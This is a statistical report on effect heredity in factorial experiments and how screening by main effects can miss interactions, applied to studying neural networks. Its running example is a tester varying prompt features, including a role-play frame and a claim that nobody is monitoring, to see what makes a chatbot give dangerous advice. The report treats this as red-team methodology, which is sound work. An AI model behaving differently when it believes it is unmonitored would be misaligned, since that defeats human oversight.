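# Effect heredity and how it can mislead safety analyses of neural networks

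## Factorial experiments and the heredity rule

In designed experiments, effect heredity is the rule of thumb that two factors rarely interact unless at least one of them also has an effect on its own. Statisticians working on industrial experiments gave it that name around 1990. Analysts use it to decide which factors to drop from a study and which explanation to believe when several fit the data equally well. Anyone who studies a neural network by switching conditions on and off faces the same decisions.

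Suppose a tester wants to know what leads a chatbot to give dangerous advice. The tester writes prompts that include or omit five features: a role-play frame, a claim that the user is an expert, a deadline, a remark that nobody is monitoring the conversation, and a request for step-by-step detail. For each feature, the tester compares the average rate of dangerous answers with and without it. Three features change the rate, but the expert claim and the deadline do not, so the tester drops those two and uses the remaining tests to study the other three.

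Dropping the deadline safely requires a stronger assumption than it seems to, because a deadline that raises the rate in half of the prompts and lowers it in the other half could also produce an average difference of zero. The tester must assume that an ingredient with no average effect has no effect in any combination, whether its partner is the expert claim, which also looked inert, or the role-play frame, which did not. Statisticians call this assumption strong heredity. Weak heredity rules out only an interaction between the two inert ingredients, so the deadline could still change the role-play frame's effect.

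### Main effects and interactions

A *factor* is a condition the experimenter sets, and the *response* is the output the experimenter measures. In a two-level experiment, each factor has two settings, − and +, which may stand for absent and present or for low and high. A *full factorial* covers every combination of settings, so *k* factors need 2^*k* runs, which is 4 for two factors and 32 for the tester's five. The design comes from agriculture. In *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, Yates (1937) explained that it is appealing because one experiment gives information on the response to each factor and on how the setting of one factor alters the response to the others.

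Take two factors, A and B, and let y(+−) be the average response with A at + and B at −. A has one effect for each setting of B:

A's effect when B is + : y(++) − y(−+)

A's effect when B is − : y(+−) − y(−−)

The *main effect* of A is the average of these two numbers, and the *interaction* AB is half their difference. In the notation of Wu (2018), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*:

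ME(A) = ½ { [y(++) − y(−+)] + [y(+−) − y(−−)] }

INT(A, B) = ½ { [y(++) − y(−+)] − [y(+−) − y(−−)] }

Swapping the roles of A and B leaves the interaction unchanged. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) gives an example from a real experiment on peas, in which the factors were nitrogen and potash and the response was the total yield over six plots.

| | No potash | Potash |
|---|---|---|
| No nitrogen | 317.3 | 307.5 |
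| Nitrogen | 365.1 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen raised the yield by 47.8 without potash and by 19.6 with it, so its main effect is the average, 33.7. Potash lowered the yield by 9.8 without nitrogen and by 38.0 with it, so its main effect is −23.9. The interaction is half the difference between nitrogen's two effects, (19.6 − 47.8)/2 = −14.1. A farmer who had tried nitrogen only on land without potash would have expected a gain of 47.8 everywhere, but would have got less than half of that on land with potash. Yates kept the factor of one half because it gives all three effects the same precision and makes it possible to recover any particular comparison by simple addition. For example, the effect of nitrogen without potash is 33.7 + 14.1 = 47.8.

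The same numbers fit in one equation. Code each factor as −1 or +1 (balanced coding), call the codes *a* and *b*, and

y = mean + ½ ME(A)·a + ½ ME(B)·b + ½ INT(A, B)·ab

The four averages in a two-by-two table determine the overall mean, two main effects and an interaction. These four numbers can take any values, so a table can have a large interaction even when both main effects are exactly zero. Heredity is the claim that real systems seldom produce such tables.

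The number of effects grows quickly as factors are added. The tester's five ingredients have 31 effects. Five of these are main effects and the other 26 are interactions: ten between two ingredients, ten among three, five among four, and one that involves all five.

### Strong and weak heredity

An effect is *active* when a stated statistical test distinguishes it from noise, and the main effects of A and B are the *parents* of the interaction AB. The names "strong" and "weak" heredity come from *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors* (Chipman, 1994), which defines both by the probability that AB is active given which of its parents are active. Under strong heredity, that probability is zero unless both parents are active, while under weak heredity it is zero only when neither parent is active. An active AB with no active parents, called a *parentless interaction*, violates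 both rules.

Zeros turn a tendency into a strict rule, and Chipman offered relaxed versions that replace them with a small number such as 0.01 because there was a known exception. Some relations in atmospheric science have the form Y = A·exp(BC). Taking logarithms gives log Y = log A + BC, which has an interaction between B and C but no main effect of either.

The parents of a three-factor interaction ABC can be defined in more than one way. Chipman used the terms one order lower, AB, AC and BC. Strong heredity then requires all three to be active, and therefore A, B and C as well. Weak heredity requires an unbroken chain of active terms, for instance B, then BC, then ABC. *Effect Heredity* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely sold statistics package JMP, gives the same two definitions. Chipman also mentioned a simpler scheme in which only main effects count as parents, whatever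 the order of the interaction. ABC then satisfies weak heredity if at least one of A, B and C is active, and strong heredity if all three are. In this report, "parent" on its own means a main effect.

Textbooks usually present heredity with two other principles. *Effect sparsity*, a term that Chipman credits to Box and Meyer in 1986, is the expectation that few effects matter. *Effect hierarchy* is the expectation that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than higher-order interactions. The pea trial fits hierarchy, with 33.7 and 23.9 for the main effects and 14.1 for the interaction.

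Sparsity and hierarchy can each hold while heredity fails, though people often confuse the three principles. Suppose that only the interaction between expert claim and deadline is active among the tester's 31 effects. Sparsity holds because only one effect is active, but heredity fails because neither ingredient has an active main effect. Or suppose that the other three ingredients have large main effects, while the expert claim and the deadline have no active main effects but a modest, clearly detectable interaction. Hierarchy holds because the main effects are the largest, but heredity still fails. Evidence for sparsity or hierarchy therefore doesn't show that the tester can drop those two ingredients.

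### From field trials to prior probabilities

Factorial experiments became popular because interactions can matter. Yates recalled that R. A. Fisher had argued in 1926 against studying one question at a time, and added an argument about crop varieties. Two varieties may yield the same at the customary dose of fertilizer, even though only one responds to heavy doses. An experimenter who tests only the customary dose will miss this valuable difference.

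Yet Yates had already used the shortcut that heredity would later justify when he analysed the pea trial. He left the third factor, slag, out of the worked table, remarking that it had "produced no effect". Soon afterwards, *Field experiments of factorial design* described layouts that gave up information on certain higher-order interactions to control for uneven soil, since agronomists "considered" those interactions "unlikely to be real effects". This was an early use of the hierarchy principle, which textbooks did not list until decades later.

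*A Reformulation of Linear Models* (Nelder, 1977) takes a different approach. The full table of averages for A and B already contains the row and column averages, so once an analyst has fitted the whole table, there is nothing left to fit for A. Nelder called A and B *marginal* to AB. Some software of the time still tested A after allowing for AB, which amounts to assuming a real interaction whose main effects are null. Nelder contended that such models "are of no practical interest".

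Marginality in this sense is the rule that a model containing the interaction AB should also contain A and B, however small their coefficients. An analyst can follow this rule even when a system has a huge interaction and no main effects. The fitted coefficients for A and B will then be near zero. Heredity, by contrast, is a prediction about the coefficients themselves, and data can refute it.

There are good reasons to follow marginality as a writing rule. Chipman points out that a model that obeys strong heredity stays the same model when a factor is shifted or rescaled, which is not true of weak heredity. But the rule also has opponents. In *The Hierarchy Principle in Designed Industrial Experiments*, Vining, Montgomery and colleagues (2005) called it arbitrary for empirical models that aren't meant to describe a mechanism. They argued that a model without the parent terms may predict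 appreciably better and be no harder to interpret.

More seriously, later authors turned the rule for writing a model into a rule for searching for interactions. Chen, Li and Wang (2020), in *An Easy-to-Implement Hierarchical Standardization for Variable Selection Under Strong Heredity Constraint*, treat strong heredity and marginality as the same property. They describe marginality as requiring analysts to consider an interaction only after its parents have entered the model. An analyst who follows this rule never checks AB when A and B appear to have little or no effect, and Nelder's argument about row and column averages does not support skipping that check.

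Chen and colleagues' own method shows that an equation can obey heredity and still reveal little about the system behind it. They select terms on a standardized scale and then convert back to the original units, which gives the parent terms nonzero coefficients. In designed experiments, the factors average zero, so the conversion would not have this effect, and they suggest a small artificial shift to produce it.

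Heredity as an empirical claim grew out of work on industrial experiments. Wu recalls visiting Japan in 1986, where manufacturers were using very compact experimental designs promoted by the engineer Genichi Taguchi and analyzing only main effects. Wu suspected that the same data could reveal interactions. Back home, Wu and Michael Hamada tried to find them, but too many models fitted the data. In 1990 they decided to discard every model that included an interaction with no active parent, and by the next day Hamada had much cleaner results. They published the method, with sparsity and heredity as its two premises, in *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing* (Hamada and Wu, 1992). *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* says the name alludes to genetic inheritance. In 1992 it referred to the weak form of heredity.

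Analysts first used the heredity rule to shorten the list of candidate effects. Later, systematic counts suggested that experiments tend to obey it. Chipman replaced the filter with prior probabilities, which let an analyst treat an effect that breaks the rule as impossible, as likely as any other effect, or anything in between.

### Three uses of the rule

Dropping factors is the most drastic of the three. An experimenter with many candidate factors runs a cheap first experiment, called a *screening* experiment, then keeps the factors with active main effects and discards the others. Some variable-selection software does the same with existing data. Chen and colleagues describe two-stage methods that choose main effects first and then consider only interactions among the chosen ones. An analyst who doubts the result can recheck the existing data, but an experimenter who has dropped a factor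 will collect no more data on it, so if dropping it was a mistake, later runs cannot reveal it.

Analysts also use heredity to choose between effects that an experiment can't separate. An experiment that covers only some of the combinations can produce a single estimate for two effects, a problem known as aliasing. In a standard eight-run design for four factors, for example, the interactions AB and CD produce the same pattern of results. If A has a main effect but C and D do not, an analyst who trusts heredity attributes the pattern to AB.

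Wu's main example of this use is a study of fatigue in repaired titanium castings, with seven factors in twelve runs. The original investigators analyzed only main effects and selected factors F and D, although the estimate for D, the heat treatment, had the wrong sign. Hamada and Wu's search instead selected F and the interaction FG. This raised the share of variation explained from 0.45 with F alone to 0.9 and resolved the puzzle about D. Their model has no main effect for G, so strong heredity, strictly applied, would have required adding G or dropping FG.

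The third use is to restrict which models a search considers at all, and Chipman worked out how much this saves. With *m* factors and all their two-factor interactions, there are m + m(m−1)/2 candidate terms, and each can be in or out of the model. Suppose *i* of the main effects are active. Strong heredity leaves i(i−1)/2 interactions eligible, those with both parents among the *i*. Weak heredity leaves every interaction that involves at least one active factor, which comes to mi − i(i+1)/2. Summing over all the ways to choose the active factors gives

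strong: Σ C(m, i) · 2^[i(i−1)/2]

weak: Σ C(m, i) · 2^[mi − i(i+1)/2]

where *i* runs from 0 to *m* and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* factors out of *m*.

| Factors | All models | Eligible under weak heredity | Eligible under strong heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 45 (70%) | 18 (28%) |
| 5 | 32,768 | 12,625 (39%) | 1,450 (4.4%) |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ (5%) | 3.6 × 10¹³ (0.1%) |

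With ten factors, strong heredity removes 999 of every 1,000 models. This saves computation and lowers the chance of selecting a spurious interaction, but the search can never find a removed model, however well it fits. *STAR* (Lei, Ramdas and Fithian, 2017) allows a similar restriction in significance testing, where the analyst can require the final list of discoveries to respect a hierarchy among interactions.

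Chipman tested what happens when a heredity prior excludes the true model. He generated 50 observations from a system in which AB was the only active term and ran the search under different priors. With low noise, priors that ignored heredity gave the true model a probability of 0.55 to 0.65, while strict strong and strict weak heredity both gave it zero. Under strong heredity, the search put a probability of 0.966 on the model with A, B and AB, so it found the interaction but also included two inactive main effects. The relaxed weak prior did better than the strict one, raising the true model's probability from 0.0012 to 0.133. This increase of about a hundredfold should catch an analyst's attention. With three times the noise, the final probability fell to 0.048, which Chipman judged too low to suggest the true model as a possibility.

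The heredity rule failed here, and Chipman's search included two superfluous parent terms. That error is fairly benign, since the search still found the interaction AB. It did so because it weighed AB and its parents together and the data contained a strong signal of AB. When the rule fails for a tester who screens main effects first and drops the factors with flat ones, the tester misses the whole interaction.

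### A neural network as the subject

The same arithmetic applies to any system, including a neural network, in which an experimenter can set conditions and measure an output. There are four obvious places to find factors in a neural network.

In experiments on neural networks, the factors can be training choices, such as whether the developer includes a certain data set or adds a certain penalty. Each combination needs its own trained network, so ten yes-or-no choices would take 1,024 training runs. Prompt ingredients take far less computation to test, because a new combination requires only another batch of queries. Individual input words can also be factors, with "present" and "deleted" as the two settings, and a twenty-word sentence then has about a million versions. Researchers can also treat components inside the network as factors, leaving each one intact or removing it. A small network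 with 144 removable parts has 10,296 pairs of them, and far more combinations than anyone could run. The response may be the rate of some behavior, a test score, or the probability that the network assigns to a particular next word.

Whether an effect counts as active depends on the noise it is compared with. Yates judged effects against the difference in yield between plots of peas that had received the same treatment. A network with random sampling switched off always returns the same output for the same input, so the variation has to come from somewhere else, usually the choice of test questions or repeated training runs. An effect that is active relative to the variation between questions may not be active relative to the variation between training runs.

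Full factorials are often impractical, so a researcher may instead change one factor at a time from a single reference condition, for example by removing each component in turn from an otherwise intact network. Such a test measures a factor's effect in that one condition, which can differ from its main effect. In the pea trial, nitrogen added 47.8 on land without potash, but its main effect was 33.7. Heredity is a rule about main effects, so it does not justify dismissing a component because a one-at-a-time test found no change.

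## How often heredity holds in published experiments

Heredity is a prediction about real systems, so anyone with data from enough experiments can check it by estimating every effect, deciding which ones are active, and counting how many of the active interactions have active parents. Two research groups have done this on a large scale. The first count appears in Li's 2006 MIT doctoral thesis, *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*. Li, Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey published it the same year as an article, *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*.

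### Lenth's method and the 2006 count

Li gathered 46 full factorial experiments from journals and textbooks, mostly in engineering, chemistry, biology and materials science. Many measured several outputs, so there were 113 responses in total. All but eight responses came from experiments with three or four factors, and the largest experiment had seven. Li used only full factorials because they allow every interaction to be estimated, which made it possible to test heredity without assuming it.

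Many published factorials have one run per combination and therefore no repeat runs from which to judge the noise. Li used Lenth's method, which estimates the noise from the effects themselves:

s₀ = 1.5 × the median size of all the effects

PSE = 1.5 × the median size of those effects that are smaller than 2.5·s₀

margin of error = t × PSE

PSE stands for "pseudo standard error". The multiplier t is the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution, with one third as many degrees of freedom as there are effects. If most true effects are zero, most of the estimates are noise. The median size of normally distributed noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation, so multiplying the median by 1.5 recovers the standard deviation. The second line repeats the calculation without the effects that look too large to be noise.

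In one of Li's examples, a five-factor experiment on the brightness of recycled laser-printed paper, the 31 effects gave a PSE of 1.56 and a margin of 3.45 percentage points. Only the main effect of sodium sulfite exceeded the margin.

A three-factor experiment has seven effects, which makes the multiplier t about 3.8, so an effect must be nearly four times the estimated noise to count as active. The seven-factor experiment has 127 effects, and its multiplier is only about 2.

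By this test, 41% of main effects were active, along with 11% of two-factor interactions, 6.8% of three-factor interactions and 2.8% of four-factor interactions. The text of both the thesis and the article also gives 7.4% for two-factor interactions and 2.2% for three-factor interactions, but the table of results lists 63 active out of 569 (11%) and 26 out of 383 (6.8%). Li's closing calculations also use 11% and 6.8%, so the table is more reliable.

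The rates that matter for heredity are those for pairs of factors with different numbers of active parents. The last two columns of this table were reconstructed from Li's rounded percentages and totals.

| Active parents | Two-factor interaction active | Pairs (reconstructed) | Active interactions (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 33% | about 160 | about 53 |
| One | 4.5% | about 201 | about 9 |
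| Neither | 0.48% | about 208 | 1 |

An interaction was about seventy times as likely to be active when both parents were active as when neither was. But an analyst who worries about missed interactions needs the reverse probability, the share of active interactions that have no active parent. In the reconstruction, fewer than 2% of the active interactions had no active parent, 14% had one, and about 84% had two. The 0.48% rate for pairs with no active parent fits one active interaction among about 208 pairs. Two among 417 would give the same rate, but would leave too few other pairs to account for the remaining 61 active interactions. The other two rates then determine the remaining counts.

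This rate is very uncertain because it rests on one case. The exact 95% confidence interval for one in 208 runs from 0.01% to 2.6%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes the pairs are independent, and pairs from the same experiment share factors and noise.

One case is also fewer than noise alone should have produced. If the test flagged 5% of inactive effects, as its nominal level implies, it would have flagged about ten of the 208 pairs even if none had a real interaction. The margin is probably stricter than its nominal level in small experiments. If so, the test also missed real interactions of modest size, with or without active parents.

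Heredity was weaker for three-factor interactions. They were active in 15% of cases when all three of their main effects were active, 6.7% when two were, 3.5% when one was and 1.2% when none were. The first rate is about twelve times the last, compared with seventy times for two-factor interactions. Of the 26 active three-factor interactions, either one or two had none of their main effects active, but the percentages are too rounded to tell which.

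### A clutch with one inert factor

Li describes one experiment in detail, and it supports heredity less than the pooled rates do. Lloyd, an engineer at the clutch maker Raybestos Manhattan, measured the drag torque of a disengaged wet clutch, which ideally transmits no torque. Lloyd tested all 128 combinations of seven factors. Five main effects were active, with sizes from 1.33 to 3.01 foot-pounds. The two inactive ones were the choice of friction material, at −0.092, and its grooving, at 0.067.

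Nine two-factor interactions were active, and grooving took part in five of them. Its interaction with rotation speed was −0.914. As in the pea trial, adding the interaction to the main effect and subtracting it gives the factor's effect at each setting of its partner:

grooving's effect at one speed: 0.067 − 0.914 = −0.85

grooving's effect at the other speed: 0.067 + 0.914 = +0.98

Grooving thus lowers drag at one speed and raises it by a similar amount at the other, so its average effect is close to zero. An engineer who screened the seven factors by their main effects would have dropped grooving and missed five of the nine interactions.

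Li nevertheless counts this experiment as strong support for heredity because the four largest interactions each had two active parents. The listed values contradict this, because the third largest interaction, between grooving and speed, had only one. Weak heredity holds, but strong heredity fails for five of the nine interactions.

Those five cases make up more than half of the nine or so active interactions in the whole collection that had just one active parent. Without the clutch experiment, the rate for such pairs would fall from 4.5% to about 2%. In that experiment, interactions were no more common among pairs with two active parents (4 of 10) than among pairs with one (5 of 10). It was also one of the experiments best placed to detect small effects, because it was the largest in the collection and had the lowest multiplier. One experiment can't overturn a pooled rate, but some of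 the pooled pattern may come from experiments too small to detect the exceptions.

### Experiments with curved responses

The second count used a better sample. *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, a set of slides by Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, describes a study they published as a journal article in 2017. They searched for papers from 1990 to 2014 on *response surface* experiments, which set each factor at three or more levels to find the best operating point. From the 24,286 results, they drew a stratified random sample, which gave 134 papers and 263 responses, and refitted the data themselves.

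They called an effect active if its p-value was below 0.05, then repeated the count with a false-discovery correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the effects called active. The figures below are from the slides, shown next to the shares reconstructed from Li's rates.

| Active parents of an active two-factor interaction | Li (reconstructed) | Weese and colleagues, p < 0.05 | Weese and colleagues, corrected |
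|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 84% | 65% | 69% |
| One | 14% | 30% | 25% |
| Neither | 2% | 5% | 6% |

The standard errors are about six percentage points for the first two rows and three for the last, so the parentless share is less than two standard errors from zero before correction and two standard errors from zero after it. The first row is more informative. In this sample, requiring strong heredity would have ruled out about a third of the active interactions, and requiring weak heredity about one in twenty.

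Li reports how often interactions were active given their parents' status, while the second study reports the parents' status given an active interaction, so comparing them requires a rough calculation. In the second study, 58% of main effects and 21% of interactions were active before correction. If the active main effects had fallen at random across the pairs, an interaction would have been active in about 41% of pairs with two active parents, 13% with one and 6% with none. The 6% is more than ten times Li's 0.48%, but it is also close to the 5% that false positives alone would produce, so it is weak evidence that interactions with no active parents are common.

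Experiments with three or more levels can also estimate quadratic effects, which measure how much the response curves as a single factor varies. About 27% of active quadratic effects belonged to a factor with no active main effect.

This happened in one of the sampled experiments, which varied two ingredients in a bacterial culture to increase the yield of lipase, an enzyme. The first ingredient, salt, had a main effect of 0.016 with a p-value of 0.87, so an analyst using a two-level screening experiment would have discarded it. Yet its quadratic effect was −0.414 with a p-value of 0.004. Yield peaked near the middle of the salt range and fell by similar amounts on both sides, so comparing high with low salt showed almost no difference. The second ingredient had a p-value of 0.037 before the false-discovery correction and 0.056 after it, so whether it counted as an active parent depended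 on which threshold the analyst preferred.

Some parentless interactions have an active quadratic effect behind them. Before correction, 5% of active interactions had no active main effect behind them, but only 3% had neither an active main effect nor an active quadratic effect. Testing factors at a third level, which is needed to detect a quadratic effect, would have given some warning of the interactions that had only quadratic effects behind them. However, many factors of interest in a neural network have only two levels, such as whether a sentence is in the prompt.

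### Biases in the published record

Both counts cover experiments that someone chose to run and then publish. Li warns that engineers usually run a full factorial experiment only after a cheaper screening experiment has removed the factors that seemed inert. Li expects this to inflate the percentage of effects that are active, for every kind of effect. Among the papers that Weese and colleagues sampled, 48 of 134 mentioned a screening experiment.

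Prior screening inflates the published percentages and also makes them poor evidence that screening is safe. A screening experiment that judges factors by their main effects discards the factors that could form a parentless interaction. The later, larger experiment never includes those factors, so the published results contain few violations whether or not the original system had any.

Pooling experiments that differ in precision introduces a less obvious bias, which can make heredity appear where there is none. Suppose half of the responses come from precise experiments, in which 70% of main effects and 20% of interactions are active, and half come from noisy ones, in which the figures are 10% and 2%. Suppose also that, within each half, whether an interaction is active doesn't depend on its parents. In the pooled data, interactions will still be active in about 20% of the pairs with two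 active parents and 4% of those with none, a fivefold difference.

Li's collection shows signs of this clustering. The reconstructed counts include about 160 pairs with two active parents, whereas scattering the same number of active parents at random would give about 119. Pooling alone probably can't explain a seventyfold difference, but the rule is likely weaker within a single experiment than the table suggests.

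Low power can push the counts in either direction. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts a dispute in which the statistician Jerzy Neyman raised this problem in 1935. Neyman constructed a case where a real interaction did not reach significance, and a factor's effects at particular settings of its partner were quite different from its main effect. Yates replied that such arguments were self-defeating, since only a factorial experiment can assess an interaction. His reply is a good defense of factorial experiments, but it doesn't help an analyst who has already run one and found no significant interaction.

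In a balanced two-level design, main effects and interactions have equal standard errors. Li found that the median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction. An interaction a quarter the size of a main effect needs sixteen times as many runs to be detected as reliably, so a small experiment will miss many interactions and leave them out of the count. This can make heredity look more common than it is, if interactions between inert factors tend to be small. A small experiment will also miss some weak parent main effects, and then an interaction that obeys heredity looks like a violation, which makes heredity look less common than it is.

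How often heredity holds also depends heavily on the range over which the experimenter varies each factor. For example, a response may be the product of two quantities, *u* and *v*.

| Range of *u* and of *v* | Each main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 20 | 2 |
| 0 to 20 | 200 | 200 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 2 |

The law is the same in all three rows, but in the first row each parent is ten times the size of the interaction, and in the last row the interaction has no parents. Industrial factors such as pressure and concentration are positive quantities, and engineers often vary them in a narrow band around a working value, as in the first row. This habit may account for some of the rule's success in industry. In a response surface study, by contrast, the experimenter tries to center the ranges on the optimum, where main effects vanish. This would help explain why Weese and colleagues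 found more exceptions.

The scale of the response also affects which interactions are active. Li analyzed every response as originally reported, but also reanalyzed the clutch data using the logarithm of the torque. The number of active two-factor interactions rose from nine to twelve, although statisticians often recommend taking logarithms because it can remove interactions. Six of the twelve had an inactive parent, and the interaction between grooving and speed became the largest of all. Weak heredity held on both scales. Even so, two analysts can reach different conclusions about the same factor if one measures the rate of a behavior and the other measures its logarithm.

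Publication bias is the hardest bias to measure. Weese and colleagues list it among their caveats as the file-drawer problem, and also note that they treated several responses from one experiment as if they were independent. Experiments in which no factor seems to have an effect are hard to publish, and they are also where one would look for parentless interactions.

Both groups also estimated every effect from the raw data instead of copying the published final models, which often obey heredity because the analyst enforced it. JMP's *Example of Effect Heredity* (2026) uses a chemical experiment in which the software highlights the interaction between catalyst and stirring rate but not the main effect of stirring rate. The user is instructed to add the missing main effect, so anyone who later counted the terms in such models would find that heredity had held.

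Few researchers seem to have revisited the question. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024), which presents a method for selecting active effects, still cites these two studies as the support for hierarchy and heredity. Other recent work assumes heredity. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) describes a method that chooses each new run of a screening experiment based on earlier results. The method assumes strong heredity to keep the computation manageable.

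In *Constructing Large Orthogonal Minimally Aliased Response Surface Designs* (2025), the simulated systems contain only interactions with at least one active parent, and only quadratic effects whose factor also has an active main effect. The first restriction would leave out only about 5% of the active interactions that Weese and colleagues counted, but the second would leave out 27% of the active quadratic effects. The simulations therefore don't test how well a design performs when heredity fails.

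### From seven factors to a hundred

The largest experiment in either count had seven factors. Someone who studies a neural network may have a hundred candidates, and small rates then apply to very large numbers of pairs. Suppose that ten of the hundred factors have active main effects, and apply Li's rates:

| Active parents | Pairs | Rate | Expected active interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 33% | 15 |
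| One | 900 | 4.5% | 40 |
| Neither | 4,005 | 0.48% | 19 |

The rule looks more reliable as a rate than as a count. Only about one in two hundred pairs of inert factors interacts, but there are 4,005 such pairs and only 45 in which both factors are active. A tester who kept only the ten active factors could find 15 of about 74 interactions. Testing all 945 pairs that weak heredity allows could find 55 but would miss the other 19.

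These expected numbers assume that the rates from published experiments apply here. The 19 is the least certain because its rate comes from one case in 208, and the confidence interval for that rate gives a range from less than one to about 106. The 40 is also uncertain, since leaving out the clutch experiment would reduce it to about 19.

The rates may also change as factors are added. The engineers in Li's collection picked three or four factors because they expected each to matter, so even the inactive ones could plausibly have affected the response. If ninety of a hundred factors were inactive, many of them would probably have no effect on the response in any combination, which would lower the rate.

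The three-factor rate presumably also falls as the number of factors grows. Ninety inert factors form 117,480 triples, and at 1.2% about 1,400 of these would be active. Few real systems can have 1,400 separately detectable interactions among factors that do nothing on their own. Li extrapolated only as far as a system with twelve factors, estimating about 7 active two-factor interactions and 15 three-factor ones.

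On the other hand, prior screening had probably removed many parentless interactions from the published record, which would make the published rates too low for an unscreened list. The two errors work in opposite directions, and neither study provides a way to tell which is larger.

Geneticists have tested thousands of factors for interactions without first screening them by main effects. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and a laboratory can delete or weaken two of them in the same cell and measure how fast the resulting colony grows. Costanzo and colleagues (2016) built more than 23 million of these double mutants for *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They counted an interaction when the double mutant grew better or worse than the two single mutants would predict. They found about 550,000 harmful interactions and 350,000 beneficial ones,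 or roughly 4% of the combinations. Essential genes, which the cell cannot survive without, interacted the most, which agrees with the general idea of heredity that factors with large effects of their own are more likely to interact.

Yeast can survive losing any one of about 5,000 of its genes. But geneticists have found many pairs of genes with *synthetic lethality*, meaning that deleting either gene alone does little harm but deleting both kills the cell. A laboratory that deleted one gene at a time and discarded the harmless deletions would miss every such pair.

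However, synthetic lethality doesn't necessarily break the heredity rule. Deleting one gene from a normal cell doesn't measure that gene's main effect, which is the average effect of the deletion with the partner gene present and with it missing. That average effect on growth is large, because the deletion is fatal when the partner is missing. A one-at-a-time test can therefore miss a pair of genes that a balanced factorial experiment can easily detect.

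## How XOR, AND, OR and masking interactions divide into effects

Synthetic-lethal gene pairs in yeast follow an OR function, since the cell survives if it has at least one of the two genes. Deleting one gene at a time misses this interaction and balanced experiments find it, but for some other functions the reverse is true. We can work out which method misses which interactions using the arithmetic from the pea trial.

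### Four truth tables

The response is 1 when a behavior occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and factors A and B can each be present (+) or absent (−). The behavior occurs under AND only when both factors are present, under OR only when at least one is, and under XOR only when exactly one is. In the masking interaction "A unless B", A produces the behavior and B suppresses it.

With XOR, adding A raises the response from 0 to 1 when B is absent and lowers it from 1 to 0 when B is present. The main effect of A is the average of these two changes, +1 and −1, which is zero. The interaction is half the difference between them, the change with B present minus the change with B absent, or (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. The same calculation gives the other rows.

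| Function | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A unless B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only XOR violates heredity. AND, OR and masking satisfy even the strong form, with main effects as large as the interaction. Masking on its own therefore doesn't undermine the rule, since a cue that completely suppresses a behavior has a main effect of −0.5, which is as easy to detect as the trigger's.

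There are 16 ways to fill a two-by-two table with zeros and ones. Six of them have no interaction, because the response is constant or depends on a single factor. Eight have one cell that differs from the other three, as AND, OR and "A unless B" do, and in these both main effects and the interaction have size 0.5. The other two are XOR and its mirror image, in which the behavior occurs when both factors are present or both are absent. Both main effects are zero in these two tables, so heredity fails in two of the ten tables that have an interaction.

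### What one-at-a-time tests miss

A one-at-a-time test needs a reference condition, and there are two natural choices. A tester can start from the empty system, with both factors absent, and add one. Or the tester can start from the intact system, with both present, and remove one. The pea trial already showed how these effects relate to the balanced ones:

A's effect with B absent = ME(A) − INT

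A's effect with B present = ME(A) + INT

A tester who compares balanced averages misses A when its main effect, ME(A), is zero. A tester who adds A to the empty system misses it when the main effect equals the interaction, and one who removes A from the intact system misses it when the two are equal in size and opposite in sign.

| Function | Add one factor to the empty system | Remove one factor from the intact system | Compare balanced averages |
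|---|---|---|---|
| AND | misses both | finds both | finds both |
| OR | finds both | misses both | finds both |
| A unless B | finds A, misses B | finds B, misses A | finds both |
| XOR | finds both | finds both | misses both |

The methods miss different interactions, so a good record for one is not evidence that another works. Published counts of how often heredity holds use balanced main effects. But a researcher who removes components one at a time from a working network can miss OR interactions, because a backup takes over from the missing part.

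With two factors, a tester who adds each factor to the empty system and removes each from the intact system can't miss anything, because A has only two effects, one with B absent and one with B present, and the tester has measured both. With three factors, the same tests can miss effects. Suppose a behavior occurs when at least two of three factors are present. Adding one factor to the empty system does nothing, and neither does removing one from the intact system, yet every main effect is 0.5.

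All three methods can also miss a factor. Suppose S determines which of two other factors matters, so that the response follows A when S is present and B when S is absent. Adding S changes nothing when A and B are both absent or both present. It raises the response by 1 when only A is present and lowers it by 1 when only B is. The main effect of S is therefore zero, and both one-at-a-time tests show no change. S has interactions of 0.5 with A and −0.5 with B, and A and B each have a main effect of 0.5. Weak heredity holds but strong heredity fails, as with the grooving in Li's clutch experiment. A tester who relies on weak heredity still pairs S with A and finds the interaction, while one who relies on strong heredity drops S.

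The results of a one-at-a-time test are also the coefficients of an equation. Code each factor as 0 or 1 (baseline coding) and write

y = θ₀ + θ(A)·a + θ(B)·b + θ(AB)·ab

In the baseline parameterization, θ(A) is A's effect with B absent. In *Q_B-Optimal Two-Level Designs for the Baseline Parameterization*, Zhou and Gilmour (2024) derive a matrix that converts balanced effects into baseline effects for any number of factors. For two factors, it gives θ(A) = ME(A) − INT and θ(AB) = 2·INT.

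| Function | θ(A) | θ(B) | θ(AB) | Heredity under baseline coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | fails |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | strong |
| A unless B | 1 | 0 | −1 | weak only |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | strong |

Baseline coding reverses the roles of AND and XOR. AND now has an interaction without its parent main effects, which violates effect heredity, while XOR satisfies it. If the intact system is the baseline instead, OR violates heredity.

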